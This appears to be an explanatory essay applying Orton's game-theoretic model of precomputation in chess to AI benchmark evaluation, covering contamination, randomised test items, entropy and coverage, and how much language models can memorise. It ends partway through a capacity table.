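# Randomised test items against memorised answers: what the theory of precomputation in games predicts for AI evaluation

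## Test items, memorised answers and mixed strategies

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. Many evaluations reuse the same published questions year after year. A model that was trained on those questions can answer them from memory, and its score then overstates what it can do. Testers can keep the questions secret or draw new ones at random. Random drawing has a counterpart in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others choose. Orton (2021), in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, showed that in chess and similar games an opponent who prepares replies in advance can exploit a predictable player, so good play has to be partly random. Orton does not write about AI evaluations, so applying the result to them requires a separate argument, and how far it applies depends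 on what the model has stored.

### What a score estimates

An evaluation consists of items, each a question or task with its correct answer or scoring rule. A benchmark is an evaluation that many people use to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, as their worked example. The GSM8K score is the share of items where the model's short answer matches the answer on file. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% use exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Exact matching takes little work, but it gives the same mark to an answer the model worked out and an answer it remembered.

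*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If a model gets 400 of 500 items right, and would answer the same way if asked again, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, the same 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, because a different 500 questions would have produced a somewhat different result.

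People usually want to know generalised accuracy, because the answers to the 500 test problems are already known. Estimating it from those problems assumes that, for the model being tested, they are like any other questions of their kind. Stored answers break this assumption. A model that has memorised all 500 answers scores 100% with a calculated standard error of zero, but the tester has learned nothing about how it would do on a new question.

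Test scores can also mislead without memorisation if the items are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues describe items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling even in part. For example, one benchmark borrows problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. AIME's examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

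The usual protection against memorised answers is the held-out item, which its keepers try to keep out of the model's training data. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to maintain a set of these items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice to outside testers. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. It also advises testers who adjust prompts and settings to raise the score on some items to report the final score on different ones, and suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for this.

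NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a programme that goes further. Developers send their models to NIST, which runs them on unpublished data in a closed environment. The programme's first tests range from 641 trials on controlling tiny semiconductor devices to 10,000 on variants in the human genome.

The words "mean to keep out" matter in the definition because outsiders can rarely check what was actually kept out. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a standard form for disclosing protective measures, but acknowledges that these disclosures are self-reported and that outsiders can't verify them.

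### Contamination and its four degrees

Contamination is the presence of test items, or of material equivalent to them, in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four routes:

- Web crawlers copy the benchmark's own files from a public repository.
- Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions reproduce the problems.
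- Datasets that teach a model to follow instructions include questions in the style of the benchmark.
- Some developers add test items on purpose, to raise a score.

Only the last of these requires bad faith. Synthetic text, which models write to train other models, adds to the exposure. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes open models trained on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of it, including worked reasoning for 250 million maths problems. With that many problems, some will probably resemble test items even if nobody copied any.

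How much a training example helps depends on how similar it is to the test item. Suppose the test item is "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 57 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 12 × 8 − 57 = 39. The training data might contain any of the following.

| Degree | Training example | Its answer | What the model could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The test item, word for word | 39 | The answer |
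| Paraphrase | "From a dozen trays, each holding eight rolls, a baker has sold 57. What remains?" | 39 | The answer, if the model connects the two wordings |
| Same template, new numbers | "A baker fills 15 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 48 rolls. How many rolls are left?" | 42 | The steps: multiply, then subtract |
| Different problem, same skill | "A cyclist rides 18 km on each of five weekdays and wants to reach 120 km by Sunday night. How far must she ride on each weekend day, if both rides are equal?" | 15 km | Practice in turning a story into arithmetic |

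A model that had stored only the number 42 would get the test item wrong, while one that had stored the two steps would get it right, along with every other item from the same template. Paraphrases and new-number versions are both near-copies, meaning training examples that differ from a test item in wording, values or setting but are solved the same way. A question about a printer who packs 12 boxes with 8 books each and ships 57 books would be a near-copy too. The cyclist problem is ordinary teaching, and it exercises the skill the test is supposed to measure.

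So contamination gradually becomes learning somewhere between the baker with new numbers and the cyclist, and researchers do not all draw the line in the same way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. *DCR* (2025) instead counts a text as contamination if its similarity in meaning to benchmark text passes a threshold. Its example pairs a benchmark sentence saying that Donald Trump is the 47th US president with a training sentence saying that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election.

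The two criteria can disagree. A question about how many rolls the baker must sell to cover the rent is close in topic to the test item but needs a different calculation. The question about the printer's books needs the same calculation, although it shares almost no vocabulary with the test item. The functional criterion is better for studying stored answers because it concerns what a model can do with what it has seen. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to judge whether the solution to one problem is enough to solve another. Spiesberger and colleagues gave most of that judging to language models.

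Developers try to remove test items from their training data, mostly by looking for matching strings. One filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, searches for runs of thirteen words that a training text and a test item share. It would catch only the exact copy among the four training examples in the table. The new-number version looks almost identical to a human reader, but the longest run it shares with the test item is six words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out more generally that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data may all remain after a developer deletes the original questions.

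### Mixed strategies

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A pure strategy is a definite plan, such as "always show heads". With a mixed strategy, a player chooses among moves at random with stated probabilities.

Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each put down a coin, hidden from the other, and then uncover both. The first player (the matcher) wins a penny from the second (the hider) if the coins match, and loses a penny to the hider if they differ. A hider who always shows the same side loses every round to a matcher who knows it.

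If the hider shows heads with probability p, a matcher who plays heads wins a penny with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of 2p − 1. A matcher who plays tails averages 1 − 2p. A matcher who knows p picks whichever option has the larger average, and so gains a penny per round at p = 1, a fifth of a penny at p = 0.6, and nothing at p = 0.5. A hider who flips a fair coin therefore breaks even on average, however much the matcher knows about the hider's habits.

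That even result is the value of the game, the average payoff a player can guarantee against the best possible opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the most one player can guarantee by mixing equals the least to which the other can hold that player. A hider restricted to pure strategies can't guarantee losing less than a penny a round, so being able to randomise improves the hider's guarantee by a penny a round. Randomising is purely defensive, so against a careless matcher who always shows tails, the coin-flipping hider still only breaks even on average, although showing heads every time would win every round.

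The coin protects the hider only while the result stays hidden. The matcher gains nothing from knowing that the coin is fair, but a matcher who sees how it landed can match the hider's move. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from choosing a move at random and then revealing it.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman show in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) that when a repeated zero-sum game calls for mixing, optimal play needs randomness in proportion to the number of rounds. If a hider tosses the coin once and then shows the same face in every round, the opponent can't predict the first round but can predict all the later ones.

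### Entropy and bounded players

To say how much randomness a plan contains, one needs a measure. Entropy is the usual one. If the possible outcomes of a draw have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = p₁ ln(1/p₁) + p₂ ln(1/p₂) + …

The natural logarithm, ln, gives the result in nats. Hubáček and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

For a fair coin, H = ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For a draw from 500 equally likely items, each of the 500 terms is (1/500) ln 500, so H = ln 500, about 6.21 nats. If the tester instead picks one favourite item 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 499, then H = 0.9 ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(4,990), about 0.95 nats. Raising e to that power gives 2.6, so this draw is about as unpredictable as an even choice among two or three items. A model that had stored only the favourite's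 answer would have the answer ready 90% of the time, compared with one time in 500 for a single stored answer under the even draw.

A bounded player is one with limited memory or computing time. Orton traces the formal study of such players to work in the 1980s by Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein, who modelled them as simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. These limits change what counts as good play, and they can help a player who needs to be unpredictable. Hubáček and colleagues note that a player with a few truly random bits can stretch them into a long sequence that looks random, provided that secure generators for such sequences exist. A bounded opponent could not tell this sequence from a truly random one, although an opponent with unlimited computing power could.

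In Orton's account of chess, players need to randomise because their computing power and memory are limited, not because their moves are hidden from each other, as in matching pennies. Both players see the whole board, so a player with unlimited computing power would always have a best move and would never need to randomise. Real players have far more time before a game than during it, so they precompute, working out replies in advance and storing them, as chess players do when they memorise openings. Because memory is limited too, preparation helps most against an opponent whose moves are easy to foresee. Varying one's moves forces the opponent to spread their preparation over more positions, but it sometimes means playing a weaker move.

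A language model under test resembles the prepared chess player in some ways. Its developer may train it for months, and it then has seconds or minutes to answer each item. A tester who always uses the same 500 items is like an opponent who always plays the same opening, and the obvious remedy is to vary the items.

Random items are easy to generate for the baker problem. A short program could choose 11 to 30 trays, 6 to 25 rolls per tray and 1 to 50 rolls sold, which makes 20,000 different items. A uniform draw from them has an entropy of 9.9 nats, well above the 6.21 of the fixed list, and a model that had stored 500 of the answers would have the answer to about one draw in 40. But a model that had trained on other items from the same template would need only to multiply and then subtract, without storing any of the 20,000 answers.

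## The precomputation game: why predictable play can be exploited

Orton's model applies to two-player zero-sum games in which the players take turns and both can see everything that has happened. Chess is the main example. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The model describes how a player can use the time before a game and how the opponent can counter this.

### Memorisation sets and what they cost

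A policy is a rule that gives, for every position, the probability of playing each legal move. Each player has a usual policy that is fast enough to use during the game, such as Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, running for one second per move. There is also a stronger policy that is too slow to use during play, such as Stockfish running for an hour per move. Before the game, a player picks some positions, called the player's memorisation set, runs the stronger policy on them and stores the resulting moves. During the game, the player looks up the stored move if there is one, which takes no time, and otherwise uses the usual policy.

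If a position is in the set, so are all the earlier positions on the way to it where the same player had to move. Orton's reason is that anyone who studies a position will normally have studied the moves leading up to it. So a player who leaves the prepared positions never returns to them. A position here means the whole sequence of moves so far, so one arrangement of the pieces takes two entries if the players could reach it by two move orders.

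Each stored position subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the result of the game. At λ = 10⁻⁵, storing 1,000 positions subtracts 0.01, or a hundredth of a win. A game is worth at most 1, so storing more than 100,000 positions at that rate always subtracts more than the game can be worth. The penalty represents limited memory. A fixed cap on the number of positions would serve the same purpose, but Orton found that a penalty per position gave the fastest algorithms.

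Both players can prepare, and they choose their sets at the same time without seeing each other's choice. The first player's payoff is

expected result − λ₁ × (positions the first player stored) + λ₂ × (positions the second player stored)

The last term keeps the game zero-sum, since whatever is deducted from one player's payoff for memory is added to the other's. Either player can use a mixed strategy by drawing a memorisation set at random. The deduction then applies only to the set drawn, just as a chess player who tosses a coin before a tournament to choose between two openings has to learn only one. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing how they choose sets.

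Preparation is less worthwhile against an opponent who varies their play. Suppose Black is preparing for White's first move, wins with a stored reply and draws without one, and each stored reply deducts 0.08 points from Black's score. A stored reply gains Black half a point when White plays the matching move, so storing it is worthwhile only if White plays that move more than 16% of the time.

| White's first move | Replies Black should store | Black's payoff |
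|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| One of three, with probabilities 70%, 20% and 10% | The 2 likeliest | 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79 |
| One of three, equally likely | 3 | 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 |
| One of ten, equally likely | None | 0.50 |

The example leaves out the disadvantage of playing weaker moves, because all of White's first moves are equally good here and White loses nothing by choosing among them at random.

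Human players have memorisation sets too. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, looked at 76,562 games from 2008 and recorded when one of the players first departed from published opening theory. Masters who departed first did so after 18 half-moves on average (a half-move is one move by one player). To know theory to that depth, a master with one reply ready for each of three likely moves at every turn must learn 98,410 moves, counting both sides' moves. With two likely moves per turn the figure is only 3,577, so the estimate depends heavily on how many moves are assumed to be likely. Chassy and Gobet prefer the larger figure, which they find plausible because two strong masters in another study seemed to remember about 30,000 half-moves each from their own games.

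They also estimate how much memorisation variety requires. Learning a second set of openings makes a player harder to predict but doubles the number of moves to learn. To have two replies ready at every turn, a master would have to learn over a million moves. Variety is therefore harder for humans than for the players in the model, because a human who switches between two repertoires has to remember both.

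### How much an opponent's habits give away

Theorem 1 concerns one player, the preparer, who faces an opponent with a fixed policy. The preparer only needs enough stored moves to reach a position where its usual policy will probably win. In chess, that might mean being a piece ahead.

To make this precise, choose a target v, such as 0.9. Suppose the preparer follows the stronger policy from the start. The handover position is the first one where the preparer, on switching to the usual policy, could expect a result of at least v. Let P be the probability that the game reaches a handover position at all, which is close to 1 if the stronger policy is much better than the opponent. Let H be the entropy, in nats, of which handover position it turns out to be, and let L be the maximum number of moves in a game. Orton proves that for any ε between 0 and 1 there is a memorisation set of at most

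L(1 − ε)e^(H/ε)

positions that gives the preparer an expected result of at least (1 − ε)vP.

Only randomness before the handover counts towards H. If an opponent always loses a piece in the same way, H = 0 even if they play unpredictably afterwards, and the preparer needs to store only one line of play.

Suppose L = 100, v = 0.9, P = 1 and H = 2 nats, which is about as unpredictable as an even choice among seven positions. With ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a result of 0.45 from 2,730 stored positions. With ε = 0.2, the guaranteed result rises to 0.72 and the number of stored positions to 1.76 million.

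The proof depends on a lemma about any random draw. List the outcomes from likeliest to least likely, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … , and let γ be the share of draws that the stored outcomes should cover. The lemma states that the z likeliest outcomes have a total probability of at least γ whenever z ≥ γe^(H/(1 − γ)). It follows by contradiction:

1. Suppose the z likeliest outcomes add up to less than γ. The least likely of them, p_z, can't exceed their average, so it is below γ/z.
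2. Every outcome further down the list is at most as likely as p_z. Each one therefore adds at least its own probability times ln(z/γ) to the entropy.
3. The outcomes further down have a total probability of more than 1 − γ, so H > (1 − γ) ln(z/γ).
4. Rearranging gives z < γe^(H/(1 − γ)), which contradicts the assumption about z.

The theorem follows from applying the lemma to the handover positions with γ = 1 − ε. The preparer stores every position on the routes to the z most likely handover positions. Each route has at most L positions, which gives the theorem's count, apart from rounding z up to a whole number. The game then reaches one of these handover positions with probability at least (1 − ε)P, and from there the preparer scores at least v on average. Even if the preparer loses every game that doesn't reach one, its average score is at least (1 − ε)vP.

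### How random good play has to be

Theorem 2 reverses the argument. Suppose that both players prepare, that they are in equilibrium, and that the opponent holds the preparer's payoff down to v. No memorisation set can then give the preparer more than v, and that includes the one from Theorem 1. Write v′ for the handover target, now that v stands for the equilibrium payoff, and write λ for the preparer's charge. Orton assumes for simplicity that the stronger policy would always beat this opponent if the preparer could use it all game, so that P = 1. The result from the Theorem 1 set, minus the cost of storing it, can't exceed v:

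(1 − ε)v′ − λL(1 − ε)e^(H/ε) ≤ v

If H were small, the storage cost would be small too, and the left side would be larger than v. So H has to be large. A convenient choice of ε gives

H ≥ (v′ − v − 0.01)(ln(1/(λL)) − 5)

for every v′ between v + 0.01 and 1. The 5 and the 0.01 go together, because e⁻⁵ is about 0.007 and Orton rounds it up. (Two inequality signs in the published proof are the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

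So the better the opponent does in equilibrium, the more randomly the opponent must play, and cheaper storage requires still more randomness. The table gives the bound for v′ = 0.91, and its last column gives the number of equally likely options with the same entropy.

| λ | L | v | Least possible H (nats) | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.1 | 1.53 | 4.6 |
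| 10⁻⁹ | 2 | 0.5 | 6.01 | 408 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 | 0.1 | 12.02 | 167,000 |

The first two rows use the storage charge and game length from the Stockfish experiment described below. The theorem's bound is weak there, because an opponent who holds the preparer to an even result needs only slightly more randomness than one coin toss in the whole game. For games of that length, a charge above 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per position makes the bound negative, so the theorem implies nothing. The bound is much stronger in the last two rows, where the storage charge is ten thousand times smaller and the game lasts only two moves, like a question and its answer.

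The theorem is also conditional, and some equilibria may involve no randomness, for instance when the preparer wins almost every game regardless. The assumption that the stronger policy always wins is hard to satisfy in chess. If the stronger policy reaches a handover position only with probability P, the same argument works with v′P in place of v′ but gives a weaker bound.

### Entropy and coverage

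Theorem 1 shows that low entropy makes a player exploitable. It is tempting to conclude that high entropy makes a player safe, but that doesn't follow. Suppose a draw produces one particular item half the time, and otherwise produces one of 2¹⁰⁰ other items with equal probability. Its entropy is

½ ln 2 + ½ ln(2 × 2¹⁰⁰) = 51 ln 2

or about 35 nats, which equals the entropy of an even choice among two million billion items. Yet a single stored answer covers half of all draws. Entropy is an average of ln(1/p), so a long tail of very rare outcomes can make it as large as one likes while the likeliest outcome stays just as likely.

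The lemma is also loose, and often requires far more storage than necessary. If N items are equally likely, then H = ln N, and the lemma guarantees coverage of half the draws only with N²/2 stored entries, though N/2 are enough. For a list of 500 items, that is 125,000 entries instead of 250. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ rare items, the lemma's figure for the same coverage is 2¹⁰¹ entries, though one would be enough. Theorem 2 inherits this looseness, so an equilibrium may need much more randomness than the theorem's minimum.

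When each item needs its own stored answer, the exact quantity is coverage. A player with room for B entries does best to store the B likeliest items, and the chance of having the answer ready is then

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_B

For N equally likely items this is B/N. In chess the sum is more complicated, because different lines of play share early positions, so one stored move there can serve many lines.

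Chess players choose some openings far more often than others. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, analysed 1.4 million games. Among sequences of 12 half-moves, about the most popular 23% accounted for 80% of the games. When they pooled sequences of all lengths, popularity followed Zipf's law, so the tenth most popular opening is about ten times as common as the hundredth. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that openings in Go follow the same law.

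A distribution like this can have high entropy and still be easy to prepare for. Suppose a list of a million items follows Zipf's law, so that the second item is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. Its entropy is 9.3 nats, the same as for an even draw from about 10,900 items. A player who stores answers to the 1,000 most likely items has the answer for 52% of draws from the million-item list, but storing 1,000 answers covers only 9% of draws from the evenly drawn list.

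Coverage in chess drops as the game goes on. Blasius and Tönjes found that beyond about 15 half-moves, rarely used sequences together made up the majority of games. They attribute this to the number of successive choices and the size of the database, not to any change in how people play at that depth. Even a player who chooses popular moves becomes hard to prepare for deep enough into the game, though the preparer may already be winning by then.

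### Finding the best memorisation set

Theorem 1 shows that a good memorisation set exists, but the set in its proof is usually not the best one. Orton also gives an algorithm that comes close to the best set against a fixed opponent. It uses the fact that storing a position can't raise the expected result by more than the probability of reaching it. If that probability is below λ, the penalty for storing a position, the position isn't worth storing.

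This threshold rules out nearly all positions. The probabilities of the positions that can occur after a given number of moves add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ positions can each have a probability of λ or more. With games of up to 100 moves and λ = 10⁻⁵, at most 10.1 million positions are worth considering. By comparison, Blasius and Tönjes quote a rough estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible chess games.

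The algorithm then works backwards from the latest of these positions. At each one it compares the expected result of switching to the usual policy with the expected result of playing the stored move and continuing, minus λ. It estimates both results by playing sample games. If continuing is better, the position is a candidate for the set. The final set contains the candidates that the preparer can reach from the start of the game without leaving preparation. The running time grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

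Finding an equilibrium, where both players respond to each other's preparation, is harder. Orton turns the problem into a game in which each player secretly decides, turn by turn, whether to keep using prepared moves or to stop for good. Counterfactual regret minimisation, an existing method for games with hidden information, can solve this game approximately by adjusting both players' strategies over many rounds. The worst-case running time is polynomial, but it grows with the cube of 1/λ. With λ = 10⁻⁵ for both players, 100 moves per game and two options per move, the main term is about 5 × 10²⁹ steps, before allowing for the accuracy required. Orton notes that the method may converge much sooner in practice, but does not test this.

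### Stockfish against a prepared copy of itself

Many chess programs play the best move they can find in the time available. Orton tested how much this weakens them against a prepared opponent. Both sides used Stockfish with 10 milliseconds per move, but one side could also store moves that Stockfish had found in 50 milliseconds. Each stored position carried a penalty of 10⁻⁵. The prepared side used the algorithm above to choose which positions to store, and it had full access to its opponent's policy.

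The unprepared side varied its moves according to a randomness setting, r. Stockfish scores each move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Orton used a softmax rule, which makes the probability of a move proportional to e^(score/r). Only Stockfish's top two moves were available in each position, so if the better one leads by Δ centipawns, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/r))

The program always plays its first choice when r is close to zero, and picks between the two moves almost evenly when r is very large. For moves half a pawn apart, it plays the better one 99% of the time at r = 10, 62% at r = 100 and 51% at r = 1,000.

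Preparation worked very well when r was small. As r increased to about 100, preparation became less effective and the best memorisation set grew. At that point, the harm from playing weaker moves offset the benefit of being harder to predict. The turning point was the same whether White or Black was preparing.

An r of 100 is a lot of randomness. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, uses the same formula to model how reliably a player can tell the best move from the second best. He estimates a scale of about 10 centipawns for grandmasters, though he warns that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Further randomness stopped helping Stockfish only when r reached ten times that estimate, at which point, by this measure, it picked the better of its top two moves less reliably than a grandmaster would.

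The turning point probably depends on the settings. With only two moves available, the worst the program could do was play its second choice, so randomising could weaken its play only so much. But each move could also add at most 0.69 nats of entropy, which limited the benefit. Against an opponent who chooses evenly between two moves, any given line has a probability below 10⁻⁵ after 17 of the opponent's moves and is no longer worth storing. With three moves to choose from, this happens after 11. Allowing more moves would therefore have made the program both weaker and harder to prepare for, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

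To keep the computation manageable, Orton counted a lead of four pawns as a win and everything else as a draw. This scoring is cautious because the prepared side gets no credit for a smaller advantage. The results are best read as a measure of how often preparation led to an overwhelming position.

White gained more from preparing than Black did, and Orton gives two reasons. One is that White starts with an advantage, so even with 50 milliseconds per move Stockfish doesn't always win as Black. Barthelemy's much deeper analysis with Stockfish puts that advantage at 0.28 pawns. The other reason is that Black moves second and has to prepare for more variations to reach the same depth. Chassy and Gobet likewise estimate that of the 98,410 moves a master learns, 59,046 are for playing Black and 39,364 for playing White.

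The experiment supports the idea behind Theorem 1, that predictable play is easy to exploit with a modest amount of memory. It provides less evidence for Theorem 2, because the unprepared side had a fixed policy and never prepared in return, and nobody computed an equilibrium for chess to check how random it was. The prepared side could also query its opponent's policy in any position, whereas a person preparing for a match has only the opponent's past games.

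### Later work and what the model leaves out

Orton's doctoral thesis, *Computationally bounded rationality from three perspectives* (2023), presents the model again alongside two other models of limited reasoning. No one else appears to have extended or criticised the model in print.

The original paper ends with an open question from the theory of computation. Suppose a chess algorithm taking one second per move could guarantee a particular result against every other algorithm with the same time limit. Looking up a stored move takes less than a second, so the guarantee would have to hold against opponents that had computed their moves in advance. Orton expects such an algorithm would have to randomise, but leaves the details to future work.

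Chess players can defeat preparation without playing weaker moves by randomising the starting position. According to Barthelemy, the first 15 to 20 moves of a top-level game often follow lines that players have analysed and stored in databases. A Dutch enthusiast suggested shuffling the pieces as early as 1792, and the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed the modern version, Chess960, in 1996. It has 960 starting positions, and choosing one uniformly at random has an entropy of 6.9 nats.

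If a master divided 98,410 memorised moves equally among the 960 starting positions, each position would get about 102. By Chassy and Gobet's way of counting, that is enough to prepare for 5 half-moves instead of 18.

The random draw also has a drawback, because the starting positions aren't equally fair. In Barthelemy's analysis, White's advantage averages 0.33 pawns but ranges from 0.81 in the most favourable position to −0.18 in the only one that favours Black. The extremes are uncertain, since the 0.81 fell to about 0.5 with a deeper search. Organisers can correct for the imbalance by having players play each position twice, swapping colours.

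The model also treats preparation as a lookup table, in which each stored move is useful in exactly one position. Chassy and Gobet call this single-use knowledge, as distinct from principles, strategies and tactical patterns that a player can apply in many positions. Studying openings seems to provide some of both. Chassy and Gobet cite an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues in which players solved problems much better in positions from the openings they specialised in than in those from other openings. The difference was about one standard deviation in skill, enough to make a grandmaster play like a master outside their speciality. The test positions came from the same types of opening, so part of the benefit of preparation probably extended to positions the players had never memorised, which a lookup table can't explain.

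## Treating an evaluation as a precomputation game

Applying Orton's model to AI evaluations requires matching each part of the game to a part of a test. The mapping below is an analogy and not part of Orton's paper, so its predictions hold only where a test works like the game in the relevant ways.

### Matching the parts

| In the game | In an evaluation |
|---|---|
| The opponent, who chooses moves and may randomise | The evaluator, who draws the items |
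| The preparer | The developer and the model it trains |
| The time before the game | Training |
| The stronger policy, too slow to use during play | The answer key, or worked solutions in the training data |
| The memorisation set | The items whose answers the model has stored |
| The usual policy | The model's ability, which it falls back on for every other item |
| The charge λ for each stored position | The memory and training that each stored answer takes up |
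| The result of the game | The score |

Some of these matches are only approximate. The preparer in the game chooses which positions to store, whereas a developer chooses the training data and the training process determines which answers the model memorises. In the game the opponent receives the charge λ, but a tester gains nothing when a developer fills part of a model's memory. It is simpler to assume a fixed limit on the number of stored answers for a test.

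Other papers also describe evaluation as a contest. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), one model writes questions and tries to refute another model's answers, and the answering model wins if no valid criticism of its answer stands. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats datasets as voters and models as candidates, and examines how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. The first contest takes place during the test, and the second uses fixed datasets. Orton's model adds an evaluator who can counter preparation by drawing items at random.

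### Coverage, ability and the score

Let c be the model's coverage, and let a be its ability, the share of items it would solve without stored answers or training on near-copies. With probability c the model has the answer ready and gets the item right. With probability 1 − c it has to solve the item, and it succeeds with probability a. The expected score is therefore

score = c + (1 − c)a

Suppose a model has an ability of 0.45 and has stored the answers to 300 of a benchmark's 500 items, so c = 0.6. Its score on the benchmark is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78. On fresh items c is zero and the score is 0.45. The difference, 0.33, equals c(1 − a), because a stored answer raises the score only on items the model would otherwise get wrong. A developer who wants a high score wants this unearned gain to be large, while a tester wants it to be zero.

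Coverage also narrows the gap between models' scores. A second model with an ability of 0.65 and the same coverage scores 0.86, so a 20-point gap in ability becomes an 8-point gap in score. If the second model has stored no answers, it scores 0.65 and ranks below the weaker first model.

*Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) uses the same formula for leaked exam questions. After a leak, the expected share of correct answers is (1 − π)ξ + π, where ξ is the share of examinees who would answer the question correctly without the leak, and π is the probability that an examinee knows the leaked question in advance. The derivation assumes that foreknowledge always produces a correct answer and is unrelated to the examinee's ability.

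The corresponding assumption for AI models is that the stored items are no easier or harder than the rest. This may be false. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Suppose the model in the example would have solved 60% of the stored items unaided but only 22.5% of the others. Its overall ability is still 0.45, but its score is now 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.69, and the unearned part is 0.24. When the stored items are easier than the rest, the simple formula overstates how much stored answers add to the score.

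Coverage depends on which items the tester draws as well as on the training data. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes the share of a benchmark that went into training from the share of an auditor's checked items that did. The two are equal only if the auditor checks the whole benchmark. In the example, coverage would be zero if the tester happened to draw only from the 200 items the model had not stored, even though 60% of the benchmark had leaked.

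### How large the store can be

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random data to measure how much a model can store. Each training example was a sequence of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model can beat chance on a sequence only if it has stored some of it. If a model gives a sequence probability p, someone with access to the model can encode the sequence in log₂(1/p) bits. If a sequence takes 100 bits to encode after training, instead of 704, the model has stored 604 bits of it.

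The models had between about 80,000 and 20 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They stored small datasets completely, but on larger ones the amount they stored levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. Doubling each parameter's precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

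Later estimates run from under 1 bit to nearly 4:

- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same kind of random data and got 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones alone, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter.
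- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on random facts with the form of "Paris is the capital of France". They measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger datasets. They also cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2 bits when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.
- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.785 bits in small models that had to learn random labels.

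Each figure is a lower bound, since training may not find the most compact way to store the data. Basareh and colleagues also dispute that capacity is proportional to model size. In their experiments, the model width needed to store a set of facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their models had a separate table entry for every name, and for the largest dataset this table made up 99% of the parameters. With the table included, capacity levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, so their results give little reason to expect large models to store much more per parameter.

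At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Storing the answers to a 5,000-item benchmark at 10 bits each (enough to pick out one of about 1,000 possible answers) would take 50,000 bits, less than two millionths of that capacity. Storing the questions word for word, at 100 tokens a question and 11 bits a token, would add 5.5 million bits, or about one part in 5,000. Any fixed benchmark of ordinary size fits easily, and would still fit at the lowest of the estimates.

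A generator can produce far more items than that. The next table assumes 10¹² equally likely items with 10-bit answers and a model that uses its entire capacity to store answers.

| Parameters | Capacity at 3.6 bits each | Answers stored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 29 billion bits | 2.9 billion | 0.3% |
| 70 billion | 252 billion bits | 25 billion | 2.5% |
| 1.6 trillion | 5.8 trillion bits | 576 billion | 58% |

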